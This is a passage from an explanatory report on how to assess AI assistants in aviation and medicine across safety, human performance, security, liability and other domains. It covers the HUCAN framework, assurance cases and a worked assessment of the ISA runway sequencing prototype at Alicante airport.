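4. *Report the results.* If the parties agree, they write the measures into their contracts. Otherwise, they can reconsider the legal arrangements, the division of tasks or the plan to deploy the system.

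In one published example, the hidden failure is that TCAS processors are too slow to update the advice. The diagram links this failure to possible liability of the manufacturer for a defective product, and of organisations and their managers. The team would next examine whether the design was unreasonably dangerous, and the manufacturer might answer that it matched the state of the art. In another example, the buyer of a software system rules out that defence in advance with a contract that makes the producer strictly liable for software defects. Such a contract changes who pays in the end, but it cannot remove an injured passenger's own rights.

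The argument maps need regular updates. According to the 2013 map for product liability, complying with a standard is not enough to protect a manufacturer. Two years later, the Spanish Supreme Court accepted compliance with mandatory rules as a defence against the allegation that the TCAS software was defective. An analyst who did not distinguish voluntary standards from binding rules would have misjudged that part of the case.

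The project later applied the whole method to remotely piloted aircraft and to ACAS X, the family of collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xa. For each, a group of aviation experts stood in for the future users of the results. The ALIAS Consortium's *ALIAS II* (2016) reports that participants found the process generally easy to follow and the proposed legal measures relevant and useful. They also raised concerns about the method's usability and its suitability for air traffic management, so the team revised the steps and diagrams. The experts' approval is encouraging, but it cannot show whether a court would allocate liability as the analysis predicts.

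Stroeve and colleagues' shorter analysis also covers responsibility and accountability. Assessors set the scope, identify the applicable law, describe who answers to whom, choose critical scenarios, assess each party's position in them, and recommend changes. They can take the scenarios from the safety or security assessment, so the legal analysis starts from accidents that specialists consider possible. They also ask whether training covers the assistant's errors and the users' own liability, and whether the just culture policy still protects staff. Stroeve and colleagues tried the accountability and responsibility questions in an interview with a director of an air traffic company.

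Because no such analysis can supply the missing court decisions, Stroeve and colleagues propose legal sandboxes, in which lawyers would try out arguments, evidence and possible outcomes before an accident happens. The regulatory sandboxes in the EU's AI Act instead test whether a system complies with the rules.

A mock trial would be one way to do this. Lawyers could take a simulator session in which a controller followed wrong advice and argue the case before experienced judges, using the session's recordings. Several panels could hear the same case with one fact changed, such as whether the controller had practised with faulty advice. If most panels cleared the controller who had not practised and found the employer negligent, the employer would have a strong reason to improve the training. Mock judgments are not binding, though, and judges may be more lenient when no bereaved families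 are in the courtroom.

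## Combining the assessments into one decision

A mock trial might persuade an employer to change an assistant's display or the training that goes with it. But a change that reduces legal risk can worsen results in another assessment domain, so assessors have to reassess every domain before approving it.

Take the hospital assistant that proposes medication doses. Suppose that doctors now copy each dose they accept into the prescription by hand. The developer offers to have the assistant fill it in, so that the doctor only has to click "approve". In every 1,000 prescriptions, doctors currently make four copying errors. The assistant also proposes ten wrong doses, of which doctors catch eight. Automatic filling would end the copying errors, but doctors who no longer type the dose would look at it less closely and catch only five of the ten. (All these figures are invented.)

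| Domain | Doctor copies the dose | Assistant fills in the dose | Likely conclusion of a separate report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6 wrong prescriptions per 1,000 | 5 wrong prescriptions per 1,000 | Slightly better |
| Human performance | Doctors catch 80% of wrong proposals | Doctors catch 50% | Worse |
| Security | 20% of the doses an attacker alters get past the doctor | 50% get past the doctor | Worse |
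| Liability | Doctors sign 2 wrong proposals per 1,000 | Doctors sign 5 per 1,000 | Worse for doctors |

The security figures assume that doctors catch altered doses as often as ordinary errors.

A safety team that looked only at its own figures would recommend the change. The other three teams would object, and a manager with four separate reports would have no obvious way to decide. But all three objections arise because doctors no longer look closely at the dose. Suppose the assistant still filled in the dose but made the doctor enter the patient's weight first, and doctors then caught seven errors in ten. Three wrong prescriptions per 1,000 would remain, fewer than with either of the other designs. A safety team working alone would have had little reason to look for this design, because automatic filling was already an improvement.

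Separate teams can also contradict each other without noticing. If the safety team had assumed that doctors would keep catching eight in ten errors, it would have predicted two wrong prescriptions per 1,000 instead of five after the change.

### HAIKU's integrated assessment

According to CORDIS, the HAIKU project began its assessments by reviewing the legal and ethical rules for AI in aviation. Its researchers then identified methods for all four domains, combined them into one framework, and applied it repeatedly to the project's assistants. To guide the design, the project planned to give the people in charge of each assistant interim reports after 12 and 24 months. As CORDIS describes them, these reports would cover safety, security and human factors, but not liability, the framework's fourth domain.

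The project also harmonised the reference scenarios and the concept of operations (a description of how people will use a system in service and who will do what) for each assistant. Specialists in different domains could therefore start from the same account of the work, which would prevent contradictions like the one about how many errors doctors catch. CORDIS's summaries contain no rule for what to do when an assistant does well in one domain and badly in another, but the HUCAN project developed one.

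### The ten domains in HUCAN

Stroeve and colleagues use ten domains, which they call key performance areas. HUCAN derived them from the AI Act, the 2019 ethics guidelines, and EASA's roadmap and guidance. The table covers the six that HUCAN added to the main four.

| Domain | What assessors examine | A question about the dose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Whether the operation can adjust to disturbances and continue | Can the ward keep prescribing safely if the assistant fails? |
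| Accountability | Whether outsiders can check how the organisation handled risks and trade-offs, and whether it can put bad outcomes right | Can an auditor find out who approved automatic filling, and why? |
| Responsibility | Whether every decision can be traced to a person or organisation | Who must act if the assistant starts proposing odd doses? |
| Efficiency | Costs and benefits for those involved | How much time does a doctor save? |
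| Societal sustainability | Fairness, privacy, meaningful work and similar concerns | Does the assistant make more errors for some groups of patients? |
| Environmental sustainability | Effects of development, use and the supply chain | How much energy do training and running the model take? |

Before they begin, assessors make four choices, which Stroeve and colleagues call the "assessment compass". They determine the level of automation, establish the technology and human readiness levels, select the domains to assess, and identify the certification objectives that apply. They may leave out a domain if an early design lacks the detail for a meaningful assessment. They must list any certification objective they set aside, because it may become relevant in a later cycle.

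### The seven-step cycle

Stroeve and colleagues adapted their cycle from existing methods for assessing safety risk. For the dose assistant, it might go like this:

1. *Set the objectives, scope and criteria.* The team decides that wrong prescriptions must become rarer than today and that doctors must catch a stated share of wrong doses.
2. *Describe the sociotechnical system.* The description includes assumptions, such as that a pharmacist checks every prescription.
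3. *Identify varying conditions.* Some are common, such as a slow network or an interrupted doctor. Others are rare, such as a server failure.
4. *Construct critical scenarios.* The team combines these conditions into chains of events that could cause serious harm or failure in at least one domain.
5. *Assess each domain.* Specialists apply their own methods to the scenarios. This step usually takes the most work.
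6. *Evaluate the combined results.* The team compares each result with its criterion and looks at all the domains together.
7. *Improve the assessment.* If the results are too uncertain for a decision, the team gathers more data or uses better methods, then returns to step 5.

The critical scenarios connect the domains. In one, a doctor on a busy night shift approves ten times the right dose for a child. Safety specialists estimate how often this will happen and whether the pharmacist will stop it. Human factors specialists find out why the doctor missed the error, and security specialists ask whether somebody could cause it on purpose. Lawyers work out who would be liable. Because they all examine the same event, the lawyers can use the measured share of doctors who miss the error, and the safety team can include the possibility of an attack in its estimates.

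The scenarios become more specific as the design matures. An early cycle may cover the whole ward in outline, while a later one may focus on how doctors use a particular screen.

### Verdicts and what follows from them

In step 6, assessors judge the assistant acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in each domain and list the factors behind each verdict. They also record which factors the result is sensitive to. For example, a verdict of "acceptable" for human performance might depend on wards staying fully staffed.

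If assessors can't tell which of two verdicts applies, they record both. Suppose they define catching at least 80 per cent of wrong doses as acceptable, 60 to 80 per cent as tolerable, and anything lower as unacceptable. In a seeded-error test, 27 of 30 doctors catch the wrong dose. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 73 to 98 per cent, so the verdict is "acceptable or tolerable". If 14 of 20 doctors had caught it, the interval would run from about 46 to 88 per cent, which would not rule out any of the three verdicts.

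Stroeve and colleagues attach a course of action to each kind of combined result:

| Combined result | Next step |
|---|---|
| At least one domain is clearly unacceptable, or too many are only tolerable and gains elsewhere do not make up for it | Redesign at the same readiness level |
| Every domain is acceptable or tolerable, with suitable trade-offs for the tolerable ones | Refine the design for the next readiness level |
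| The results are too uncertain for a verdict, but more data or other methods could help | Reassess the same design |
| The results are highly uncertain for several scenarios and domains | Consider a redesign |

Before a redesign, assessors tell the developers which scenarios and conditions caused the poor result. They also share what they know about the domains with good results, so that the developers don't make those worse while fixing the problem. The design team decides what to change.

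If the assistant moves to the next stage, the assumptions behind its good results can become requirements. The dose assistant's safety verdict relied on a pharmacist checking every prescription, so the hospital would have to have a pharmacist on duty at night too. If a simulation gave acceptable results with a certain failure rate for a communication link, designers can set that rate as the maximum for the real link.

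### Why an average can hide a failure

A single score would be easier to present than ten verdicts. Suppose that assessors score a design from 0 to 1 and give it 0.9 for safety, 0.8 for human performance, 0.2 for security and 0.7 for liability. The average is

(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.65

and the design passes a threshold of 0.6. It would still pass with a security score of zero, because the average would then be exactly 0.6. Under a rule that every domain must reach at least 0.5, the design fails on security.

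Giving security more weight helps only if the weight is large. If the other three domains share the remaining weight equally, security needs more than a third of the total before this design fails. Assessors could also multiply the scores and take the fourth root, which penalises very low scores more heavily:

(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.56

The design now fails, but the developer could raise the result to about 0.62 by improving the liability score from 0.7 to 1, perhaps with better contracts and insurance. The design would then pass, although it would be as easy to break into as before.

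Averaging also assumes that a tenth of a point for liability is worth as much as a tenth of a point for safety, which nobody has shown. Some domains overlap. Doctors' overreliance on the assistant can lower the scores for safety, human performance and responsibility, so an average of ten domains may count that one weakness three times.

Setting a minimum for every domain avoids these problems but makes assessors more likely to reject a good design by mistake. If they recognise adequate performance nine times in ten and their errors are independent, an adequate design has about a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) of passing in all four main domains. With ten domains, the chance falls to about 35 per cent.

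Stroeve and colleagues' rule works like a minimum, because one clearly unacceptable domain stops the design. Their double verdicts make a wrongful rejection less likely, since a borderline result can lead to a better assessment instead. Their rule also allows tolerable results, and therefore trade-offs, whereas a stricter minimum would require every domain to be fully acceptable.

### When a trade-off is legitimate

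Assessors can't trade some requirements for gains elsewhere. A hospital may not break the law on patient data to save time, and European aviation rules forbid a security measure that creates a new unacceptable risk to safety. *HUCAN*, the project's own overview by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, compares how two European bodies rank their aims. The SESAR research programme considers many kinds of performance, provided a new system preserves safety. EASA makes safety its primary objective and judges technical systems' performance by its effect on safety. Neither approach would let a provider accept more accidents in return for fewer delays.

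Providers face choices between efficiency and safety. Stroeve and colleagues point out that more flights in the same airspace generally produce more conflicts between aircraft. An assistant that lets controllers handle extra traffic may therefore offset some of the safety it adds. If each flight becomes 20 per cent safer and the number of flights rises by 25 per cent, the expected number of accidents stays the same. If conflicts rise faster than traffic, as they often do, the number of accidents could increase. A provider should decide in advance whether its safety criterion applies to each flight or to the whole airspace.

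Within such limits, Stroeve and colleagues want organisations to make trade-offs methodically, acknowledge and document them, and keep reviewing whether they are still appropriate. A documented trade-off can still be unfair, for instance if some people gain from it while others lose. Automatic filling would save the hospital doctors' time, but the doctors would sign more wrong doses and carry more legal risk. The hospital could offset some of that risk by agreeing to pay the doctors' legal costs. The arrangement would be harder to justify to a patient who received a wrong dose, especially if asking doctors to enter the weight would have prevented the error. Before accepting a loss in one domain, assessors should therefore ask whether another design would avoid it at a reasonable cost.

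A trade-off may also be reasonable only for a time. Weak security may be tolerable in a prototype that uses invented patient data on an isolated computer. Once developers connect the prototype to hospital records, an attacker could harm real people, so assessors have to reassess its security.

### Assurance cases

HUCAN's verdicts show how a design performs in each domain, but not necessarily how a result in one domain depends on another. An assurance case can make such dependence explicit. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use. One common form consists of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Adelard, a consultancy, used this form in a manual funded by the nuclear industry. Its *Safety and assurance cases* describes the manual as the first for safety cases about computer-based systems.

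Adelard has been developing safety cases that take security into account since 2009. In aerospace, the SEISES project combined safety and security assurance for embedded systems (computers built into other equipment). *Security and Safety Assurance for Aerospace Embedded Systems* describes where the two kinds of work converged and the lessons from three demonstrators.

For the dose assistant that makes doctors enter the patient's weight, the main claim might be that its errors cause no more than three wrong prescriptions per 1,000. The argument is that the assistant proposes at most ten wrong doses per 1,000 and doctors catch at least seven in ten. Three supporting claims need evidence:

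| Supporting claim | Domain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 proposed doses per 1,000 are wrong | Safety | A test on stored patient records |
| Doctors catch at least 70% of wrong doses | Human performance | A seeded-error test on a simulated ward |
| Attackers cannot alter the records that doctors use to check a dose | Security | An attempt by independent testers to break into the records system |

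The human performance claim depends on security, although the calculation contains no figure for it. The patient records were correct during the seeded-error test, so doctors could check the dose against them. If an attacker changed a child's weight in the record and the doctor entered that weight, the assistant would propose a dose that matched it, and even a careful doctor might find nothing wrong. The test therefore doesn't show how well doctors would catch wrong doses after a successful attack.

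Setting out the argument also shows how uncertainty accumulates. If assessors are 95 per cent sure of each of the three claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15 per cent. Somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough, because an assurance case does not include a rule for deciding. A team trying to support a claim may overlook evidence against it, so the organisation should ask someone else to try to refute the case.

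Researchers at the University of York have proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, a form of safety case for AI. Developers who use it address safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity, and acknowledge the trade-offs between them. They join the social, ethical and technical parts into one traceable argument. They also follow established safety practice, such as judging a system in the setting where people will use it. The method covers both narrow tools and general-purpose models.

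A team could use the HUCAN cycle to find scenarios and produce evidence, then use an assurance case to explain to an authority why that evidence justifies approval.

### How much the result depends on the assessors

Two competent teams could follow the HUCAN cycle and reach different verdicts on the same assistant. Safety may have fixed, numerical limits, but Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that such criteria are less common in other domains. Human factors alone covers matters as different as communication and teamworking, and each may need its own criterion. Stroeve and colleagues say that writing the criteria down gives a basis for structured argument, and that assessors list the positive, negative and uncertain factors in tables alongside their verdicts. Readers can then see the reasons for a verdict and dispute it, but two teams could still weigh the same factors differently. Stroeve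 and colleagues also want to use quantitative methods, such as agent-based simulation, on more mature designs. These would help most with safety and much less with responsibility or fairness.

The word "tolerable" leaves even more room for judgement. Stroeve and colleagues don't say how many tolerable domains are too many, or how large a gain must be to make up for a tolerable result. A manager who wants to keep a project going could interpret both generously. A universal limit would be arbitrary, since three tolerable domains may be harmless in one design and dangerous in another. But each team could set its own limits in step 1, before it knows the results. The researchers in the Swedish breast screening trial similarly decided beforehand how large an increase in the interval cancer rate they would accept.

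Designers may also end up assessing their own work. In Stroeve and colleagues' framework, assessors identify problems and the design team decides how to solve them, but the same people can do both. Outsiders have done little to test the framework itself. Its worked example is an assistant from the HAIKU project, and Barry Kirwan, one of the framework's three authors, also published research for that project. Stroeve and colleagues say they chose a HAIKU assistant because they had good access to the project.

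Such access is useful early on, when insiders know a design's weak points and can still change it cheaply. Stroeve and colleagues also want regulators to take part from low readiness levels, and count independent auditing of data, algorithms and design processes as part of accountability. An organisation following this approach would also have outsiders check the verdicts, at least before using them to support an application for approval.

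HUCAN presented the framework to experts from regulatory authorities (including EASA), developers, organisations that would deploy such systems, and researchers. Lanzi and colleagues report that the group considered the approach sound and useful, but that developers and deployers had difficulty applying it. They asked for practical guidelines and for methods that fit better with the way industry already validates its systems. Lanzi and colleagues agree that development teams urgently need practical tools. They also report wide support for adding certification to the performance areas that aviation already uses, because this avoids entirely new methods.

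The verdicts are also more reliable in some domains than in others. Stroeve and colleagues concede that they have few methods and little practical experience outside safety and human factors. HUCAN's toolbox contains no method for learning assurance, and Lanzi and colleagues refer users to work by EASA and others for it. Two domains may therefore both appear as "acceptable" even though specialists tested one in a simulator and judged the other from a short interview. A decision-maker has to read the supporting details to notice the difference.

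Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet compared the HUCAN framework's results with those of other approaches. They recommend such comparisons, and trials to test whether the framework's feedback improves real designs. Researchers could start by planting known flaws in the description of an assistant, such as a shared data feed and an unrealistic task for the operator. Several teams could then assess it, some with the HUCAN cycle, some with an assurance case and some with separate reports for each domain. The researchers could count how many flaws each team found, how many sound features it wrongly criticised, and how often teams using the same method reached the same decision.

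## A worked case: a runway sequencing assistant for Alicante airport

Stroeve and colleagues tried out their framework on the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a HAIKU prototype for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain. ISA, which has not entered service, proposes the order of landings and takeoffs on the airport's single runway. Its developers hoped it would let controllers safely handle more aircraft, lower their workload at busy times and help them keep track of the traffic.

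The researchers chose ISA partly by elimination. Two of HAIKU's other assistants only provide information, which makes them an easy test, and the one for urban air traffic did not yet contain any AI. The assistant for diverting aircraft involved commercial secrets, and FOCUS assumes a pilot flying alone, which no airline allows today. For ISA, they had a realistic tower simulator, licensed controllers, and managers willing to discuss how they would govern AI. A team assessing a commercial product may get less cooperation.

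### How ISA works

ISA first predicts how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands, based on the aircraft's position, speed and characteristics. It uses XGBoost, a machine-learning technique that adds together the outputs of many small decision trees. The developers trained two versions of the model, one for each runway direction. Their data came from about 1,000 hours of training simulations, with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 take-offs.

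An optimiser then looks for the order that gets the last aircraft on or off the runway as early as possible. It accounts for taxi times and other details of each flight, and Alicante's controllers helped define its constraints (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025, *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*). It also keeps a minimum time between consecutive aircraft, which the user can change.

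In Stroeve and colleagues' example, a Ryanair aircraft is about to land, KLM321 is due to take off next, and BAW412 will land after that. Suppose the Ryanair aircraft lands at 12:00:00, BAW412 is due at 12:04:00, and ISA keeps aircraft at least 90 seconds apart. (The times are invented.) KLM321 can take off at any time from 12:01:30 to 12:02:30. This order is also the quickest, because if KLM321 waited for BAW412 to land, it could not leave until 12:05:30.

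BAW412 then flies faster than expected, and the model changes the aircraft's predicted landing time to 12:02:30. To take off at least 90 seconds before that, KLM321 would have to go by 12:01:00, only a minute after the Ryanair aircraft landed. ISA therefore moves BAW412 to second and KLM321 to third, with take-off at 12:04:00. Under the old order, BAW412 might have had to break off its landing and KLM321 to abandon its take-off. A controller might notice the excess speed without help, but ISA can detect it while the aircraft is farther out.

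The controller sees the traffic as a column of electronic strips, one for each aircraft. When ISA changes the order, the position numbers of the affected aircraft blink, a magenta box highlights the change, and a short text gives the reason, for example that BAW412 is approaching too fast. The controller can click for more detail, and supervisors can review a log of all changes after the shift.

The controller accepts the new order by clearing BAW412 to land first, as there is no "accept" button. To reject it, the controller clicks on KLM321 and clears it for take-off by radio, and ISA restores the old order. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the screen. ISA cannot speak to pilots, so they don't change their plans until the controller gives an instruction. But a controller who was watching the runway for those ten seconds may look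 back at the new order without knowing it has changed.

### Domains, criteria and scenarios

Stroeve and colleagues classified ISA as Level 2A and assessed two designs. They placed the first, which had early versions of the sequencing software and display, at level 4 for both technology and human readiness. The second, the final prototype, had completed level 5 on both scales. They covered seven of their ten domains, leaving out security and the two kinds of sustainability, and used relative criteria, which compared work with ISA to current operations.

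They describe two critical scenarios. In the first, an arriving aircraft is due to land before another takes off. ISA calculates that the departure has time to go first and swaps them, just as something near the runway distracts the controller. After some confusion, the controller clears the departure, as the screen suggests. By then the arriving aircraft is close, and its crew has to go around. The controller's delay may have used up a margin that ISA had estimated correctly, or the estimate may have been wrong from the start, for instance because the wind was unlike anything in the training data.

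In the second scenario, ISA moves an arriving aircraft ahead of a departure, but the controller disagrees and clears the departure anyway. The arriving aircraft may have to go around if ISA's estimate was correct, but if the estimate was wrong, the controller has avoided a needless delay. Assessors who counted overrides would therefore learn little about safety unless they also knew when each aircraft would have landed.

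### Safety scanning, focus groups and task analysis

Safety scanning uses a questionnaire to find unresolved issues in a plan for an air transport operation. Its 108 questions cover 22 basic conditions for safety, from regulation to the design of equipment. The user answers "yes", "partially" or "no" and has to justify each answer in writing. For ISA, one expert and a moderator completed the questionnaire in under two hours, and the analysis took another hour.

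The scan flagged nearly every topic in operational safety. The developers had not yet considered fuel emergencies or hijackings, and possibly not military activity either. Any of these could affect ISA. Training would need to show controllers examples of ISA's errors, and controllers might stop cross-checking a tool that was usually right. These are points to investigate, since safety scanning does not produce a verdict. Stroeve and colleagues recommend scanning designs early, but the expert could already cite two simulations, so ISA's developers probably got the results rather late.

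The expert also noted that nobody had evaluated ISA's security. HAIKU's framework covered security, but by February 2024 the project had not yet applied it to ISA, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. This matters because ISA depends on position and speed data, so an attacker who made BAW412 appear slower than it was could lead ISA to leave KLM321 in front of it.

The developers had held focus groups with tower controllers and supervisors early in the project to decide how ISA and the controller would divide the work. The controllers would make the decisions, and in an emergency their judgement would take priority over ISA's suggestions. ISA would propose no more than the next three aircraft. The developers then showed controllers still pictures of the display for normal traffic, heavy traffic, bad weather and emergencies, and used their comments to set the message length,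 colours and interaction speed. This work took ten people five days.

For the task analysis, four people spent two days drawing a chart of who does what at each moment, what is really happening, what the controller believes and what ISA has calculated. At the start of the BAW412 example, ISA has data showing that the aircraft is too fast, and the controller doesn't know. Ten seconds later, the strips are blinking and the controller knows that ISA is working out a new order, but ISA is still preparing its explanation. Controllers in the simulator complained that some explanations came too late, which a reader of the chart might have predicted.

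### Why a false alert seemed worse than a missed one

The HAZOP, a guided search for ways each step could go wrong, took place in Madrid between the two main simulations. Three tower controllers who had used ISA in the first simulation took part, along with the ISA product owner (also a tower supervisor), a chairman and a secretary. They examined normal use, the handover between shifts and a go-around. The group had no data scientist, so they considered only what ISA displays and how a controller responds, not the causes of errors inside the software.

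In one case, ISA fails to detect that BAW412 is too fast. The group expected the controller to reorder the aircraft as usual, perhaps a little late, and thought the pilots might notice their speed during the landing checks. In the other case, ISA raises an alert although BAW412 is flying normally. The group considered this more serious. A false alert gives the controller a reason to abandon a sound procedure, which a missed alert does not. The controller may lose time working out what is wrong, speak to pilots more often, or adopt a more dangerous order that ends in a go-around. Controllers and pilots may also lose trust in ISA.

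False alerts could be common even if ISA is fairly accurate, because most aircraft do not approach too fast. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 arriving aircraft approach too fast, and that ISA detects 19 of them but also raises an alert for 2 per cent of the other 980. That makes about 20 false alerts, so roughly half of all alerts would be false. Developers could make ISA less sensitive, but it would then miss more aircraft that are too fast.

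The group's ranking depends on controllers still checking for fast aircraft themselves. Its own table lists an unsafe landing sequence as a possible consequence of a missed alert. A controller who has learned to expect an alert may notice a fast aircraft too late.

The HAZOP group proposed that ISA move at most three strips at a time, so that one change doesn't set off a cascade of others. The group also suggested a short delay before ISA reorders aircraft, a way to explicitly accept or reject a proposal, and training in spotting false alerts. Controllers wanted to use ISA only intermittently, to keep up their skills. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports that they would mostly turn to it when their workload was high. But they would then be relying on ISA when they were least able to check it.

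At the end, the controllers and the product owner felt they had tested ISA's weaknesses and could compensate for its failures. They had only discussed those failures, though, and the group recommended checking in a later simulation or in training whether controllers would notice a false alert.

### The check against 95 requirements

After the first main simulation, the ISA design team spent a day with human factors specialists going through HAIQU, the questionnaire on human-AI teaming. By then it had grown to 180 requirements, and 95 of them applied to a Level 2A assistant at ISA's stage of development. The specialists left out training and organisational readiness because it was too early to assess them.

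ISA did well overall. Licensed controllers had helped design it, and they could override it or switch it off. But the team answered "no" when asked whether ISA can show how uncertain it is. This weakness matters for false alerts, because a controller has more reason to check an estimate that could be off by a minute than one that could be off by five seconds. ISA also could not show which data it had ignored or what trade-offs it had made. The team thought some of this information could go into the more detailed explanations, because controllers would be too busy to take it in during operations.

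At least one "yes" looks doubtful in hindsight. The team said ISA can alert people to their own mistakes by blinking, but this hardly meets the requirement if users don't understand the signal. In the later simulation, controllers asked the developers what the blinking and the exclamation marks meant.

### Eight controllers in the tower simulator

In spring 2025, eight controllers each worked a long session in a full simulator of the Alicante tower, with ISA running on a laptop. They had 3 to 17 years of experience, 8.7 on average. After training with ISA, they were free to use it or not. Traffic peaked at 40 landings and take-offs an hour. The researchers interviewed each controller afterwards.

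Before the simulation, the developers turned some of EASA's objectives into aims for ISA. The table gives four of them, with the controllers' opinions.

| EASA's objective | Aim for ISA | What controllers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a poor strategy and propose a better one | Recognise when the user's actions lead to a poor sequence, and suggest another | Some found that ISA adapted well when pilots did not comply, but controllers also saw room for greater efficiency |
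| Tolerate users' errors | Keep recommending a sequence after manual changes | All agreed that ISA adapted to their decisions |
| Explain clearly and unambiguously | Explain each sequence and each change | The explanations were clear |
| Explain at the right time | Explain with minimum delay, and offer more detail | The timing was mostly right, but some wanted more time to react |

In the second row, the developers' aim is weaker than EASA's objective. EASA asks for a system that tolerates errors, whereas the developers asked for one that tolerates any manual change. A controller who overrules ISA for a good reason has made no error, so the controllers' agreement does not show how ISA would respond to a real mistake.

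Controllers valued ISA most as an extra safety net that could warn them of conflicts. They wanted clearer highlighting of sequence changes, sound alerts for critical warnings, shorter explanations and faster updates. ISA did little to improve efficiency. Some controllers found it too cautious, and it could not adapt to controllers' different ways of working.

These opinions are useful for improving the display, but the assessors had chosen to compare ISA with current operations. Stroeve and colleagues report no matching runs without ISA and no counts of go-arounds, delays or conflicts. The expert who did the safety scan said two simulations had shown a workload benefit, but the researchers give no workload scores.

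The simulation also did not test whether controllers notice wrong advice, although the HAZOP group had recommended such a test. Researchers could have planted one false alert near the end of each session, so that it would not affect the controller's earlier work. Even if all eight controllers had caught it, the true miss rate could have been as high as 31 per cent. But if three had cleared an aircraft into a dangerous gap, the developers would have known that the display or the training had to change first.

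The test was also easy for the landing-time model, because it had learned from simulated flights at Alicante and the controllers used it with the same kind of flights. Real pilots may brake late, cut corners or meet winds that a simulator does not reproduce. CORDIS lists a report on the performance of HAIKU's AI models, but neither Stroeve and colleagues nor Venditti and colleagues give the model's average error. An error of 30 seconds would be harmless in a four-minute gap, but at 40 movements an hour it would be a third of the 90-second average gap.

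### Forty questions for a company director

To assess accountability and responsibility, a human factors and safety expert interviewed a director of the air traffic company helping to develop ISA. The interview took half a day, including about two hours on the 40 questions. The questions drew partly on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework and partly on experience of how air traffic companies deal with serious incidents. The director had to imagine that, some time after ISA entered service, a near miss on the runway reached national social media. An error by ISA and the controller's overreliance on it might both have contributed to the near miss.

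The director said the safety director would take charge after such an incident. The company would relieve the controller, suspend ISA while somebody checked it, and store its logs. It would restore the service quickly but probably at a lower capacity. Executives already sign a yearly statement of their accountabilities, which could be extended to AI. If the company updated ISA with new training data, the updated system would have to pass a benchmark that included simulation before it was used. The director's biggest worry was that controllers would lose the skills they need when ISA fails.

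Some of the director's answers are promises, because the company uses no AI-based systems yet and so has no records of how well it supervises one. When the interviewer asked whether the company monitors the performance and error rates of its AI, the director answered "100%!" and said that monitoring would be constant. Yet Stroeve and colleagues list the lack of a defined approach to monitoring risk and learning from experience as a weakness of the final design. Talking through an accident was worth half a day, because it exposed gaps that the director had not thought about. In a real application for approval, assessors would also ask for documents such as the crisis plan, the just culture policy and the results of risk assessments.

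Stroeve and colleagues assessed liability by reasoning through possible accidents, without a court case to guide them. A controller who follows wrong advice from ISA may be liable. But if ISA is highly reliable and the company raises traffic levels because of it, almost any controller would come to depend on it. Blaming the one on duty would then conflict with just culture.

### The combined result

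The table gives the verdicts on both designs, which Stroeve and colleagues call illustrative. Where it lists more than one verdict, the assessors were uncertain.

| Domain | First design | Final prototype | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Any of the three | Acceptable or tolerable | ISA adds a safety net, but controllers may not detect a wrong sequence |
| Resilience | Any of the three | Acceptable or tolerable | ISA warns of conflicts early, but its landing times may be poor in unusual conditions |
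| Human performance | Any of the three | Acceptable or tolerable | Explanations are clear, but some are late and controllers may rely on ISA too much |
| Accountability | Any of the three | Acceptable or tolerable | The company has a safety plan, but no defined way to monitor and learn from AI |
| Responsibility | Any of the three | Any of the three | Reporting lines are clear, but the developers' responsibilities are undefined |
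| Liability | Not assessed | Tolerable or unacceptable | The controller may be liable after wrong advice |
| Efficiency | Not assessed | Tolerable | ISA is sometimes too cautious and does not adapt to individual controllers |

At the first stage, the assessors could not rule out any verdict in the five domains they examined. For the final prototype, they ruled out "unacceptable" for safety and human performance without having tested whether controllers catch ISA's errors. That is hard to justify, because both domains could still be unacceptable if controllers follow most of ISA's false alerts. In the assessors' defence, ISA was an early prototype, controllers kept full authority, and experienced controllers expected to cope. But the nurses and physicians who did badly with misleading advice were also free to reject it.

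The people who made the judgements were also close to the project. Barry Kirwan co-wrote the framework, drew up the HAIQU requirements and co-wrote Venditti and colleagues' paper on ISA's explanations. The product owner took part in the HAZOP, and the director worked for a company with a stake in ISA. Their knowledge of ISA surely helped them find its faults, but outsiders might have been slower to rule out the worst verdict.

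Even these fairly generous verdicts were not enough for ISA to move on. Its developers had planned to reach technology level 6 by the end of 2025. Stroeve and colleagues concluded that the prototype had been tested at that level without achieving it, and that it could not go on to level 7, which means trials in a working tower. They recommended changes in every domain they had assessed, and the design and management teams accepted them all. The changes include:

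- an indicator of how certain each proposal is
- training on the conditions in which ISA is less reliable
- a landing-time model developed with data from real operations
- faster updates and earlier explanations
- regular work without ISA, so that controllers keep their skills
- defined responsibilities for developers, maintenance engineers, controllers and managers

Some of the proposals conflict. The HAZOP group wanted a short delay before ISA changes the sequence, to filter out brief errors in the data, while the controllers in the simulator wanted faster updates. If ISA waited ten seconds to confirm that BAW412 was too fast, it would raise fewer false alerts, but every genuine alert would come ten seconds later.

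The assessors also proposed three ways to reduce their uncertainty. They would plant wrong advice in further simulations, test the landing-time model on real traffic and unusual conditions, and build a computer model of the whole runway operation. This model could estimate how often an aircraft would enter the runway when it should not, and how that rate changes with the amount of traffic.

### What the assessments cost

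Stroeve and colleagues estimate how many days each method took and how many people it involved. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit on the effort, since not everyone will have worked full-time throughout.

| Method | Days | People | Person-days at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety scanning | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Focus groups and early mock-ups | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Task analysis | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| HAZOP | 1 | 7 | 7 |
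| HAIQU check | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Simulation | 90 | 8 | 720 |
| Director interview and liability analysis | 1 | 2 | 2 |

(The cost estimate has seven people in the HAZOP, one more than the list of participants.)

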